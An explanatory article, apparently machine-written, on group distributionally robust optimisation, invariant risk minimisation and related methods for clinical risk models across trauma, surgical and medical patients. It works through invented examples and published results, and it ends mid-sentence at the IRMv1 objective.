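# Group DRO, invariant risk minimisation and VREx for clinical prediction across patient groups

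## Why can a model that is accurate on average fail one group of patients?

A clinical prediction model takes a patient's hospital data, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, and returns the probability of an outcome like death before discharge or kidney failure within two days. Developers usually fit one model to all their patients and judge it by its overall performance. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, warn that a model with good average accuracy can do drastically worse for some subpopulations, whose care may suffer if clinicians act on its output.

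Researchers hope to prevent this with three training methods from general machine learning. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (VREx) aim to learn relations between inputs and outcome that hold in every group.

### Averages, groups and measures

The usual loss for a model that outputs probabilities is cross-entropy, or log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model gives a patient a 10% chance of dying, the loss is 0.11 if the patient lives and 2.30 if the patient dies. The model's *risk* on a set of patients is its average loss over that set, not a patient's chance of dying.

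A *group* is a set of patients that someone defines before training, such as trauma patients (the papers on IRM and VREx call it an environment). If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the patients and the model $f$ has risk $R_g(f)$ on it, the overall risk is

$$R(f) = \sum_g p_g R_g(f).$$

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or *pooled training*, picks the model that minimises this sum. It ignores group labels, so each group's weight is its share of the patients. *Worst-group error* is the error in the group where the model does worst, and the term means little unless the metric is named.

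The table gives an example from an invented hospital that treats three kinds of patient. "Internal disease" means illness treated by internal medicine, as opposed to injury or surgery. The last column gives the log loss of a crude rule that uses each group's death rate as the predicted risk for every patient in it.

| Group (invented numbers) | Share of patients | Death rate | Log loss, pooled model | Log loss, crude rule |
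|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 15% | 8% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Surgery | 35% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Internal disease | 50% | 18% | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The average log loss is 0.27. Cutting the trauma loss from 0.25 to 0.15 would be a big improvement for trauma patients, but it would lower the average by only 0.015. Cutting the internal disease loss by just 0.03 would lower the average by the same amount. Pooled training minimises this average, so the trauma loss has little influence on the model.

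Which group is worst off depends on the measure. Internal disease has the highest log loss, but a large part of that 0.36 comes from the *base rate*, the share of patients in a group who have the outcome. Whatever the model, an outcome that affects 18% of patients is harder to predict than one that affects 5%. Compared with the crude rule, the pooled model reduces log loss by about a quarter in surgery and in internal disease, but by only a tenth in trauma. The model therefore improves predictions least for trauma patients, even though their log loss is below average.

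Real data show the same effect of the base rate. Pfohl and colleagues trained a pooled model to predict death in hospital from the records of about 212,000 patients at Stanford, then split the results by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher losses.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*) is the probability that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the base rate. In the Stanford data the overall AUROC was 0.83, but it ranged from 0.89 for ages 30 to 45 down to 0.73 for ages 75 to 90. It was also 0.73 for ages 18 to 30, though that estimate is very uncertain. The overall figure includes pairs of one old and one young patient, which can be ranked fairly well by age alone. It can therefore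 be higher than the AUROC among old patients, who account for most of the deaths.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or *AUPRC*, depends on the base rate, unlike AUROC. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. AUPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall, and random scores give a value equal to the base rate. AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely for the same model. Zheng and colleagues (2025) predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.96 and an AUPRC of 0.49 in one database, and 0.93 and 0.22 in another.

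*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% chance of dying should die. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability from a calibrated model leaves its AUROC unchanged but understates every patient's risk.

Much of the research uses intensive care records, because hospitals have shared large collections of them:

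- MIMIC comes from a single hospital in Boston, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.
- eICU covers more than 200 hospitals across the United States.
- HiRID comes from the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, and records measurements at short intervals.

Zheng and colleagues' two databases were MIMIC and eICU.

### How trauma, surgical and medical patients differ

Base rates differ a lot even within one intensive care unit. *Cumulative lactate and hospital mortality in ICU patients* (van Beest, Brander and colleagues, 2013) describes a Dutch unit where surgical patients made up 44% of patients but 27% of deaths, while patients from medical wards made up 27% of patients and 43% of deaths. That works out at a death rate of roughly 11% for surgical patients and 29% for medical ones. Many surgical patients are there for planned observation after an operation, whereas medical patients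 are not routinely sent to intensive care.

Some of that difference persists between patients with similar records. In *Occurrence and adverse effect on outcome of hyperlactatemia in the critically ill*, Khosravani, Shahpori and colleagues (2009) fitted a regression for death in intensive care to admissions in and around Calgary. It adjusted for age, severity of illness, intensity of treatment and blood lactate, which builds up when tissues get too little oxygen (and for other reasons too). With all these equal, the odds of death relative to a medical patient were 0.08 after cardiac surgery, 0.48 after other surgery, and 1.64 for trauma and neurological patients, whom the hospital coding did not separate. If a medical patient had a 20% chance of dying, a patient with the same values would have a chance of about 2% after cardiac surgery, 11% after other surgery and 29% in the trauma and neurological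 category. A model that isn't given the admission category has to predict roughly the same risk for all four patients.

Their regression shifts the odds up or down by category but gives lactate the same effect everywhere. There is reason to doubt that a single effect is right, because a high lactate has different causes in different patients:

- **After injury** it mostly reflects blood loss. *The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* recommends lactate for estimating how much a patient has bled, with the caution that it may be less reliable if the patient has been drinking.
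- **In sepsis**, a dangerous reaction to infection, a lactate above 2 mmol/L is part of the current definition of septic shock.
- **After heart surgery** the timing matters. According to the review *Type B Lactic Acidosis*, a rise while the patient is on the heart-lung machine, or within four hours afterwards, typically goes with poor oxygen delivery and a worse outlook. A later rise generally comes despite adequate delivery.

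The systematic review *Incidence of late-onset hyperlactatemia and association with clinical outcomes* found only six studies of late rises in lactate. Most of the studies in heart surgery patients suggest that the late rise is harmless, but they recorded very few deaths. In the Calgary study, the only one of general intensive care patients, 27% of the patients with a late rise died, against 4% of those whose lactate stayed normal.

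Small, special groups can differ even more. *Risk factors of post-operative severe hyperlactatemia and lactic acidosis following laparoscopic resection* describes 22 patients with a mean lactate of 6.9 mmol/L after removal of an adrenal tumour, none of whom died within 30 days. High lactate after surgery is not harmless in general, though. *Biomarkers in predicting mortality among ICU patients with sepsis* cites a large Spanish study of patients with lactate of 5 mmol/L or more, in which the best cut-off for predicting death was lowest after cardiac surgery (6.2 mmol/L) and highest after cardiac arrest (11.8 mmol/L). Very high values are a bad sign almost whatever the cause. *Severe hyperlactatemia in unselected surgical patients* reports that 89% of its patients with sepsis and 76% of those with haemorrhagic shock died in intensive care.

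Treatment also changes what a reading means. For the first phase of major bleeding after injury, *Blood Transfusion for Major Trauma in Emergency Department* cites European advice to control the bleeding at once, restrict fluids and aim for a systolic blood pressure of 80 to 90. For sepsis, the 2026 international guidelines, as NEJM Clinician summarises them, put fluids before vasopressors, the drugs that tighten blood vessels. A pressure of 85 may be what the trauma team intends, but a model given only the number cannot determine whether it is.

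Patient groups can also differ in who gets tested. In Calgary, clinicians ordered lactate when they saw a need, and about 12% of admissions had no measurement on the first day. Khosravani and colleagues counted those patients as not having a raised lactate. This is sensible, but it means the variable partly reflects what clinicians suspected. If surgical and medical teams order the test for different reasons, a missing value means something different in each group.

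A pooled model can still predict well for every group despite these differences. If its inputs include the patient's group, and it has enough flexibility and enough patients from each group, it can learn a separate relation for each one without losing accuracy on the others. Problems arise when the group is missing from the inputs, the model is too rigid, or the group has too few patients to distinguish its pattern from noise.

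### Gaps in a real alarm system

*FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for auditing hospital alarm systems for performance gaps between patient groups, and tests it on a model trained on HiRID. The model averages ten sets of decision trees to produce a continually updated score for the chance of circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. The audit used a test set of about 5,000 patients and counted any score above 0.445 as an alarm.

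Audits of this sort usually group patients only by age, sex and ethnicity. Hoche and colleagues also grouped them by reason for admission and by whether they were surgical. Trauma is one of their admission categories, but the others are based on organ systems (cardiovascular, neurological, respiratory and so on), and surgical patients are spread across them, so the categories do not correspond exactly to trauma, surgery and internal disease.

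Neurological patients had the largest gap. The model caught 48% of their episodes of circulatory failure, against an average of 76% over the seven admission categories. When 6 to 12 hours of warning were possible, their typical warning time was about four hours shorter than that of other patients. Yet the model's AUROC was slightly higher for them than for other patients.

The model ranked neurological patients well against each other, but few of their scores reached the alarm threshold, which was the same for all patients. Only 6% of them had an episode, compared with 35% of cardiovascular patients, and the model gave them low scores even when failure was coming, averaging 0.13 against 0.24 over all categories. Calibration was also worst in this group. Cardiovascular patients had the opposite problem, with the lowest AUROC of any category (0.88) but better than average detection of episodes.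 Someone training for "the worst-off group" would therefore pick a different group depending on the measure they used.

Hoche and colleagues suspect that the label is part of the problem. Circulatory failure is defined by blood pressure and lactate, and the typical mean arterial pressure was 14 mmHg higher in neurological patients than in the rest, so the same cut-offs may not identify the same condition in them. If so, changing the training objective will not help much, because every objective would be fitting the same doubtful labels. Neurological patients were also the most likely to have no lactate measurement at all in the training set, where the audit checked for missing values. Across all patients in that set, the model's recall was 0.115 lower at times without a valid lactate value.

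The gaps between these groups were mostly small. The model caught about 80% of episodes in both surgical and non-surgical patients. Trauma patients had a better AUROC than the rest and did significantly worse on only one of fifteen performance metrics, calibration error, although their warning was 40 minutes shorter where 6 to 12 hours of warning were possible. Only 61 trauma patients had an episode, so these figures are rough. The audit's significance tests are also of limited use because they compare 100 resamplings of the same patients, so even a difference of 0.001 in the false alarm rate between men and women came out as significant. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, and they don't support the idea that the smallest group always fares worst. Hoche and colleagues make the same point.

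### Known groups and unseen ones

Researchers mean two different things when they ask for a model that works for every group, and papers on "robustness" often run them together.

One goal is good performance on every group in the training data, even under *subpopulation shift*, where the test data contain the same groups in different proportions. If the new shares are $q_g$, the new risk is $\sum_g q_g R_g(f)$, which is a weighted average of the group risks and so cannot exceed the largest of them. Suppose the invented model moves to a trauma centre with 60% trauma, 20% surgery and 20% internal disease. Its log loss becomes 0.25, a little better than before. On a ward with internal disease only, it becomes 0.36, and no mix of the three groups can make it worse. Lowering the worst group's risk therefore lowers the upper limit on the model's risk across all possible mixes, provided that the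 patients within each group still resemble those in the training data.

The other aim is *domain generalisation*, good performance on a group, hospital or period that was absent from training. The guarantee does not cover these cases. If the invented hospital opens a burns unit, the three losses in the table do not limit the loss there. When Zheng and colleagues tested their model across databases, its AUROC was 0.81 and 0.76, compared with values above 0.9 within each database. A new hospital can differ in its patients, testing habits and treatments all at once.

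To predict well in this second case, a model has to rely on relations that still hold in the new place. In the literature, a *spurious feature* is an input whose relation to the outcome changes from group to group. The term is a little too strong for an input like lactate, which is informative in trauma, after surgery and in sepsis, but in different ways. A model can use lactate differently in each known group. If the group is new, we can't tell which of those uses applies, and it may be safer for the model to rely on lactate less.

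The same three categories can be used to study either subpopulation shift or domain generalisation. A study that trains on trauma, surgery and internal disease and reports performance on the worst of the three is about subpopulation shift. If it trains only on surgery and internal disease and then tests on trauma, it is about domain generalisation. A method that performs best on one of these problems may well be outperformed on the other.

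## How does GroupDRO train for the worst-off group?

Pooled training weights each group's risk by its share of the patients. GroupDRO ignores the shares and minimises the largest of the group risks:

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f).$$

This amounts to preparing for the worst possible mix of the groups. If the shares $q_g$ can be any non-negative numbers that add up to one, then

$$\max_g R_g(f) = \max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(f).$$

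The two sides are equal because the weighted average can't exceed the largest group risk, and it equals that risk when all the weight is on the worst group. In the invented hospital, the largest group risk is the internal disease loss of 0.36, which GroupDRO trains the model to reduce.

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a set of possible test distributions, and the choice of set matters a lot. A common choice is every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that this can make a model prepare for implausible cases. They use only mixtures of known groups, which is more realistic but requires someone to define the groups beforehand. Training requires the group labels, but the model does not take them as inputs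 because they may be unknown when it is used. In a hospital the reason for admission is usually known, so a developer could add it to the inputs.

### One update, step by step

The maximum is awkward to minimise directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates the weights and the model in turn. In its batch form, each round has three steps:

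1. Compute the current model's average loss $\ell_g$ on a batch of patients from each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell_g}$, then divide all the weights by their sum:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q \ell_h}}.$$

3. Move the model's parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta \sum_g q_g \ell_g.$$

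The step size $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights move, and $\eta_\theta$ does the same for the model.

Suppose the three invented groups start with equal weights and $\eta_q = 1$. Their losses of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.36 give factors of 1.284, 1.162 and 1.433. Dividing each factor by their sum gives new weights of about 0.331 for trauma, 0.300 for surgery and 0.370 for internal disease.

That is a small change from one third each, but the weights are far from the 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50 of pooled training. Trauma has more than twice the weight it has in pooled training. Internal disease has less, even though its loss is the highest, because the groups started with equal weights regardless of size. The worst group comes to dominate only after repeated updates. If the losses stayed where they are, internal disease would have 69% of the weight after ten updates and over 99% after fifty. In real training,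 the losses change as the model does, and the weights change with them. The speed of this shift depends heavily on the step size. Pfohl and colleagues tried values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and at 0.01 a single update would move none of these three weights by more than 0.0004.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which emphasised the group with the highest average loss at every iteration, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual update has a convergence guarantee when the loss is convex (roughly, when it has a single valley), as in logistic regression. The expected gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged model and the best achievable one has an upper bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. This guarantee does not cover neural networks. The extra computing time is under 5%.

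Fixed group weights cannot always replace GroupDRO's updates. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights leads to the GroupDRO solution, but finding it requires solving the GroupDRO problem first. If the loss is not convex, such a set may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where GroupDRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

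### Networks that fit every training case

A large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly, which leaves GroupDRO no differences in training loss to correct. If every group's training loss is close to zero, the factors $e^{\eta_q \ell_g}$ are all close to one and the group weights stop changing. The weights also hardly matter, since any weighted average of near-zero losses is near zero. The model is already optimal on the training data, both for the worst group and on average, so the worst group's errors appear only on new cases.

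Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three tasks outside medicine. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model has to identify the hair colour of celebrities, and few of the blond celebrities are men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are misleadingly common in the contradictions.

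With standard settings and long training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. On new CelebA pictures, both had an accuracy of about 95% on average but 41% in the worst group. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by less than one point on MultiNLI. The gain was larger on Waterbirds, from 60% to 77%.

Worst-group accuracy under GroupDRO rose when Sagawa and colleagues prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way was to strengthen the L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters small by adding a multiple of their squares to the loss. They raised this multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, and worst-group accuracy reached 85% and 87% respectively. Early stopping gave similar results. They stopped after one pass through the data for the image tasks and after three for MultiNLI,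 where a stronger penalty had not helped.

Under these restrictions a model has to make some errors, and the training objective affects which groups they fall in. Pooled training gave up accuracy on the small groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21% with the strong penalty, far below the 60% it reached without a strong penalty. Comparing that 21% with GroupDRO's 85% therefore overstates GroupDRO's advantage. A fairer comparison gives each method the penalty and stopping time that suit it best, as Sagawa and colleagues did in a separate analysis. That analysis also included upweighting, a simple alternative that samples every group equally often.

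| Worst-group accuracy, each method tuned | Pooled training | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

GroupDRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image tasks, sampling the groups equally was enough to achieve most of the gain in worst-group accuracy. These results made the method well known, but the tasks suited it because Sagawa and colleagues knew which misleading feature to build the groups around. The method tolerated some error in the groups. When the researchers replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes to make 64 groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 87% to 79%.

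### Why reweighting can lead nowhere

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) offers a theoretical explanation for the failure without regularisation. The explanation covers any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, including methods that change the weights during training.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds a multiple of each example's input vector to the parameters. The weights change only the multiples, so the parameters can move only within the space that the vectors span. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the examples perfectly, so every weighting that drives the training loss to zero ends at that point. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten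 digits, five zeros and a one. Pooled training, fixed weights and GroupDRO all ended with the same parameters.

The result extends to very wide neural networks, where the predictions of the different methods get closer as the width grows. With the log loss used in classification, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin between the classes, again regardless of the weights. A little regularisation doesn't help. If the regularised model's training loss stays below $\epsilon$ and the network is wide enough, its predictions in the squared-loss case differ from those of ordinary training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Regularisation has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data to make a real difference, which agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

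The theorems assume a linear model or an extremely wide network, trained for a very long time. A clinical logistic regression with 50 inputs and 20,000 patients can't fit every outcome, so the group weights do affect its final coefficients. Many clinical networks also stop training early. Pfohl and colleagues stopped when performance on held-out patients no longer improved, so vanishing training loss is probably not the main reason GroupDRO seldom beat pooled training in their tests.

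### Adjusting for group size

Even a well-regularised model tends to do worse on new cases than on its training cases, and the drop is usually larger for small groups. In Waterbirds with the strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Training loss therefore understates the problem in the small group. Sagawa and colleagues compensate with an extra term:

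$$\min_f \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

where $\hat R_g$ is the training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training examples and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The extra term doesn't depend on the model. It only changes which group counts as the worst, and so which group gains weight.

If the invented hospital has 1,000 patients, 150 of them are trauma patients and 500 have internal disease. With $C = 3$, the adjustment adds 0.245 to the trauma loss and 0.134 to the internal disease loss. Both adjusted losses are about 0.49, but trauma's is very slightly higher, so trauma becomes the worst group. With ten times as many patients, $C$ would have to exceed 9 to make trauma the worst group.

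The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, though average accuracy fell by about three points. On CelebA the gain was only 1.1 points. A larger $C$ is not always better, since $C = 4$ helped the small Waterbirds groups but hurt the large ones.

### A high loss or a high base rate?

The main difficulty in medicine is that GroupDRO treats the group with the highest loss as the one the model serves worst, even when a high base rate explains the loss. Adjusting for group size doesn't address this.

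This problem hardly arises in the original experiments, because Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by the label as well as the misleading feature. Everyone in the group of blond men is blond, for example, so the label is certain within that group. A group of trauma patients, however, includes both deaths and survivors. A developer could split each patient group by outcome too, but training for the worst of the resulting groups would tend to give deaths far more weight than their frequency justifies, making the predicted risks too high.

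The part of the loss that comes from the base rate is easy to calculate. If a share $p$ of the group has the outcome, the entropy of the outcome is

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

measured in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. It equals the log loss of the crude rule, which predicts the group's death rate for every patient. Pfohl and colleagues subtract this entropy from each group's loss before updating the weights:

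$$q_g \propto q_g \exp\{\eta_q(\ell_g - H_g)\}.$$

The table applies this to the invented hospital, again for one update from equal weights with a step size of 1.

| Group (invented numbers) | Log loss | Base-rate entropy | Loss minus entropy | New weight, plain loss | New weight, adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 0.25 | 0.279 | −0.029 | 0.331 | 0.345 |
| Surgery | 0.15 | 0.199 | −0.049 | 0.300 | 0.338 |
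| Internal disease | 0.36 | 0.471 | −0.111 | 0.370 | 0.317 |

Plain GroupDRO shifts weight towards internal disease, where the model improves most over the crude rule, while the adjusted version shifts weight towards trauma, where the model improves least.

Plain GroupDRO can even make predictions worse for the neglected group. Suppose a change to the model lowers the internal disease loss from 0.36 to 0.34 and raises the trauma loss from 0.25 to 0.33. The objective improves because the largest loss has fallen, but the model now predicts worse for trauma patients than the crude rule does.

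But subtracting the entropy can overcorrect. A perfect model has a loss of zero, so a group's adjusted loss can't fall below minus its entropy. In the Stanford records that Pfohl and colleagues used, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 30 died in hospital, which gives an entropy of about 0.04. For patients aged 75 to 90, the death rate was 4.1% and the entropy about 0.17. If a model improves on the crude rule by more than 0.04 for the older patients, the younger patients will rank as worse off even if the model predicts all of the younger patients' outcomes perfectly. Dividing the loss by the entropy would avoid this, but could give great weight to groups with very few events.

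Rare outcomes also make the adjustment noisy, because Pfohl and colleagues estimated the entropy from each training batch. A random batch of 512 Stanford patients contains about 59 aged 18 to 30. In roughly two out of three batches, none of them died, so the estimated entropy is zero.

Their other repair replaces $\ell_g$ in the weight update with one minus the group's AUROC, so weight moves to the group in which the model ranks patients worst. The model still trains on the weighted log loss, because maximising AUROC directly would improve the ranking without regard to calibration. Setting the weights by AUROC avoids the base-rate problem but can miss other failures. For example, it would tend to move weight away from the neurological patients in the audit by Hoche and colleagues, whose episodes the alarm often missed despite a good AUROC. Pfohl and colleagues found that neither repair consistently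 improved on pooled training.

### Comparing each group with its own best

Entropy accounts only for the base rate. Two groups with the same death rate can still differ in how well their records predict who will die, and a model can do little to lower the loss of a group whose inputs carry no information. Therefore, in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) minimise the worst group's *excess loss*, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss this type of model could achieve for it.

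This can single out yet another group. Suppose the best achievable losses in the invented hospital are 0.24 for trauma, 0.11 for surgery and 0.33 for internal disease. The excess losses are then 0.01, 0.04 and 0.03, so surgery has the most room for improvement, whereas internal disease was worst by plain loss and trauma by the entropy-adjusted loss. Trauma patients benefit least from the model, but their loss could fall by only another 0.01.

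The best achievable loss for each group is unknown, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by cross-validation. They train separate models for each group on some of its patients and measure the loss on the rest, until every patient has been held out once. They choose the type of model by a second cross-validation within each training set, because choosing and testing on the same patients would make the estimate too optimistic. In most of their experiments, they then lower the estimate by a margin for statistical uncertainty, which is larger for small groups, because an estimate that is too high would understate how much the model could improve for that group.

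Konti and colleagues group patients by which tests they have on record, not by clinical category. Their model has a separate first stage for each group and a shared final stage, so its results don't come from the new objective alone. They used a survey of 17,005 American adults to predict cardiovascular disease, grouping people by how much of the assessment they had completed. Plain GroupDRO, trained only on the inputs that all the groups shared, did slightly better than the new method, with a worst-group log loss of 0.523 against 0.548. The groups' achievable losses were similar, so the new method had little to correct. When they gave each group a different set of inputs, chosen to make the achievable losses differ more, the new method had the lowest worst-group loss, 0.590 against 0.622 for the next best.

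It failed on small groups in a dataset of 920 heart patients from four hospitals, where it had a higher worst-group excess loss than any of the alternatives, again with separate inputs for each hospital. A likely reason is that the margin for uncertainty cut the estimate of the best achievable loss at the Swiss hospital, which had only 123 patients, from 0.237 to 0.027. This made it look as if a better model could remove nearly all of that hospital's loss. A small trauma group could mislead training in the same way.

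### A separate expert for each group

The repairs described so far change how GroupDRO compares the groups. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, NeurIPS 2025) also changes the model. A single classifier may be too restrictive when the best decision rule differs between groups. The paper's network learns one set of features shared by all groups and has a separate final layer, called an expert, for each group.

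Training considers every combination of expert and group. With three groups there are nine losses, including that of the trauma expert on surgical patients. If $R_{i,j}$ is the risk of expert $i$ on group $j$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \left[ \sum_i R_{i,i}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{i,j}(\theta) \right].$$

The sum trains each expert to predict well for its own group, the maximum penalises the worst mismatch, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. When a new case's group is unknown, the method averages the experts' outputs or weights them with a small additional network.

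On eight standard benchmarks, the method's worst-group accuracy averaged 69.5%, or 70.0% with the additional network, compared with 67.4% for GroupDRO and 57.6% for pooled training. Extra final layers alone explain little of the gain over GroupDRO, since GroupDRO with several of them reached only 67.8%. But the method only slightly outperformed simpler ones. Fixed weights that balance the groups gave 68.7%, and LISA, which blends selected pairs of training examples, gave 69.3%.

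The only medical data in these tests are images. On chest X-rays, with groups defined by race and gender, worst-group accuracy was 75.0% for the new method, 74.5% for GroupDRO and 75.7% for fixed weights, against 50.2% for pooled training. A second test involved detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. Average accuracy was 87.8% for the new method and 68.4% for GroupDRO, but the new method started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Pooled training that started from the same network reached 84.2%, so the earlier training on photographs may account for most of the difference.

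For the three clinical categories, the hospital would usually know which expert to use, so protection against mismatches would be less useful. The maximum is also taken over plain losses, as in GroupDRO. With unequal base rates, the largest of the nine losses would probably come from applying the trauma or surgery expert to internal disease. Training would then concentrate on a mistake the hospital could avoid by reading the admission record.

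## How do IRM and VREx look for relations that hold in every group?

Group DRO limits the loss on any mix of the known groups, but not on new ones. IRM and VREx are meant for groups that are missing from the training data. Both start from the idea that an input's relation to the outcome should hold in another group of patients if it comes from a causal mechanism, such as the biology of a disease, but may not hold if it comes from habits of care or record-keeping.

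The link between smoking and lung cancer is a simple example of a mechanism. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) points out that the share of smokers can differ from hospital to hospital while the relation between smoking and the diagnosis stays the same. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a habit of care, a hospital sepsis pathway that prescribes a particular set of tests whenever staff suspect an infection. A model can learn to look for those tests instead of the biology of sepsis, and may then predict well in that hospital but badly in one with a different pathway.

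Within one hospital's data, both are just correlations, and the tests may well be the stronger one. Comparing groups helps distinguish them, because a relation that changes from one known group to the next will probably change again in a new one. IRM applies this idea to the best classifier in each group, and VREx to the losses.

### A cause and a consequence

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the problem with an artificial example in which the outcome $Y$ is a number rather than an event. It has one cause, $X_1$, and one consequence, $X_2$:

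$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

In a hospital, $X_1$ could be the extent of an injury, $Y$ how ill the patient becomes, and $X_2$ how much monitoring the staff order in response. The training data contain two groups, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The table gives the best linear rule in each group for each choice of inputs.

| Inputs | Best coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Best coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error in the two groups |
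|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule that uses the cause alone is the same in both groups, but its error on the training data is more than ten times as high as that of the other rules. Pooled training therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$. GroupDRO does too, and would end with the coefficients for $\sigma^2 = 20$ because that group has the higher error.

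Relying on $X_2$ works well as long as new groups resemble the old ones. But if another hospital orders the same monitoring for every patient, $X_2$ no longer carries any information, and a rule that depends on it can be wrong by any amount. The error of $\hat Y = X_1$ stays bounded however $X_1$ and $X_2$ change, provided the noise in $Y$ is also bounded.

However, if a hospital will only use the model on patients like its own, this protection removes most of the model's accuracy and provides no benefit.

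### IRM's two-level problem

IRM treats a model as two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns the inputs into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every group at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_g R_g(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_g(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } g.$$

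The outer level minimises the total loss. The inner level requires that no other classifier on the same features has a lower loss in any group. In the example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ meets this constraint because the best coefficient is 1 in both groups. A representation that keeps only $X_2$ does not, because the best coefficient is 0.952 in one group and 0.976 in the other.

With log loss, the best classifier predicts the frequency of the outcome among patients with the same features. The constraint therefore means that patients with the same features must have the same risk, whichever group they belong to.

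This condition is hard to meet with clinical categories, because the features have to explain the whole difference in death rates between trauma, surgery and internal disease. Age, severity of illness, intensity of treatment and lactate would not be enough as they are, since the odds of death in the Calgary regression still depended on the reason for admission. Adding the admission category to the features does not help, because no two patients from different groups would then share the same features. A flexible enough classifier could be optimal in every group while using any number of spurious features, so the constraint would have no effect.

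Whether an invariant predictor uses only the direct causes of the outcome depends on how the groups can differ. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the inputs and a limited change in how noisy the outcome is, but the average outcome given its direct causes must stay the same. A predictor that is invariant across all such groups uses only those causes, but training data contain only a few of these groups.

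### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The two-level problem is hard to solve because every change to the features requires a new minimisation in each group. IRMv1 replaces it with an objective that ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

Arjovsky and colleagues base their penalty on the gradient of each group's risk with respect to the shared classifier. This gradient is zero if the shared classifier is already the best one for that group. Penalising the distance between the shared classifier and each group's own best classifier would fail even in the small example. As a model shrinks its use of $X_2$ towards zero, each group's best classifier needs an ever larger coefficient to compensate. The distance then jumps at the point where the model stops using $X_2$, which is the solution that training is supposed to find.

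They also fix the classifier in advance. Features twice as large with a classifier half as large give the same predictions, so training could shrink the penalty by rescaling the two parts without changing any prediction. Setting the classifier to the number 1 prevents this. The representation then becomes the whole model $f$, and the objective is

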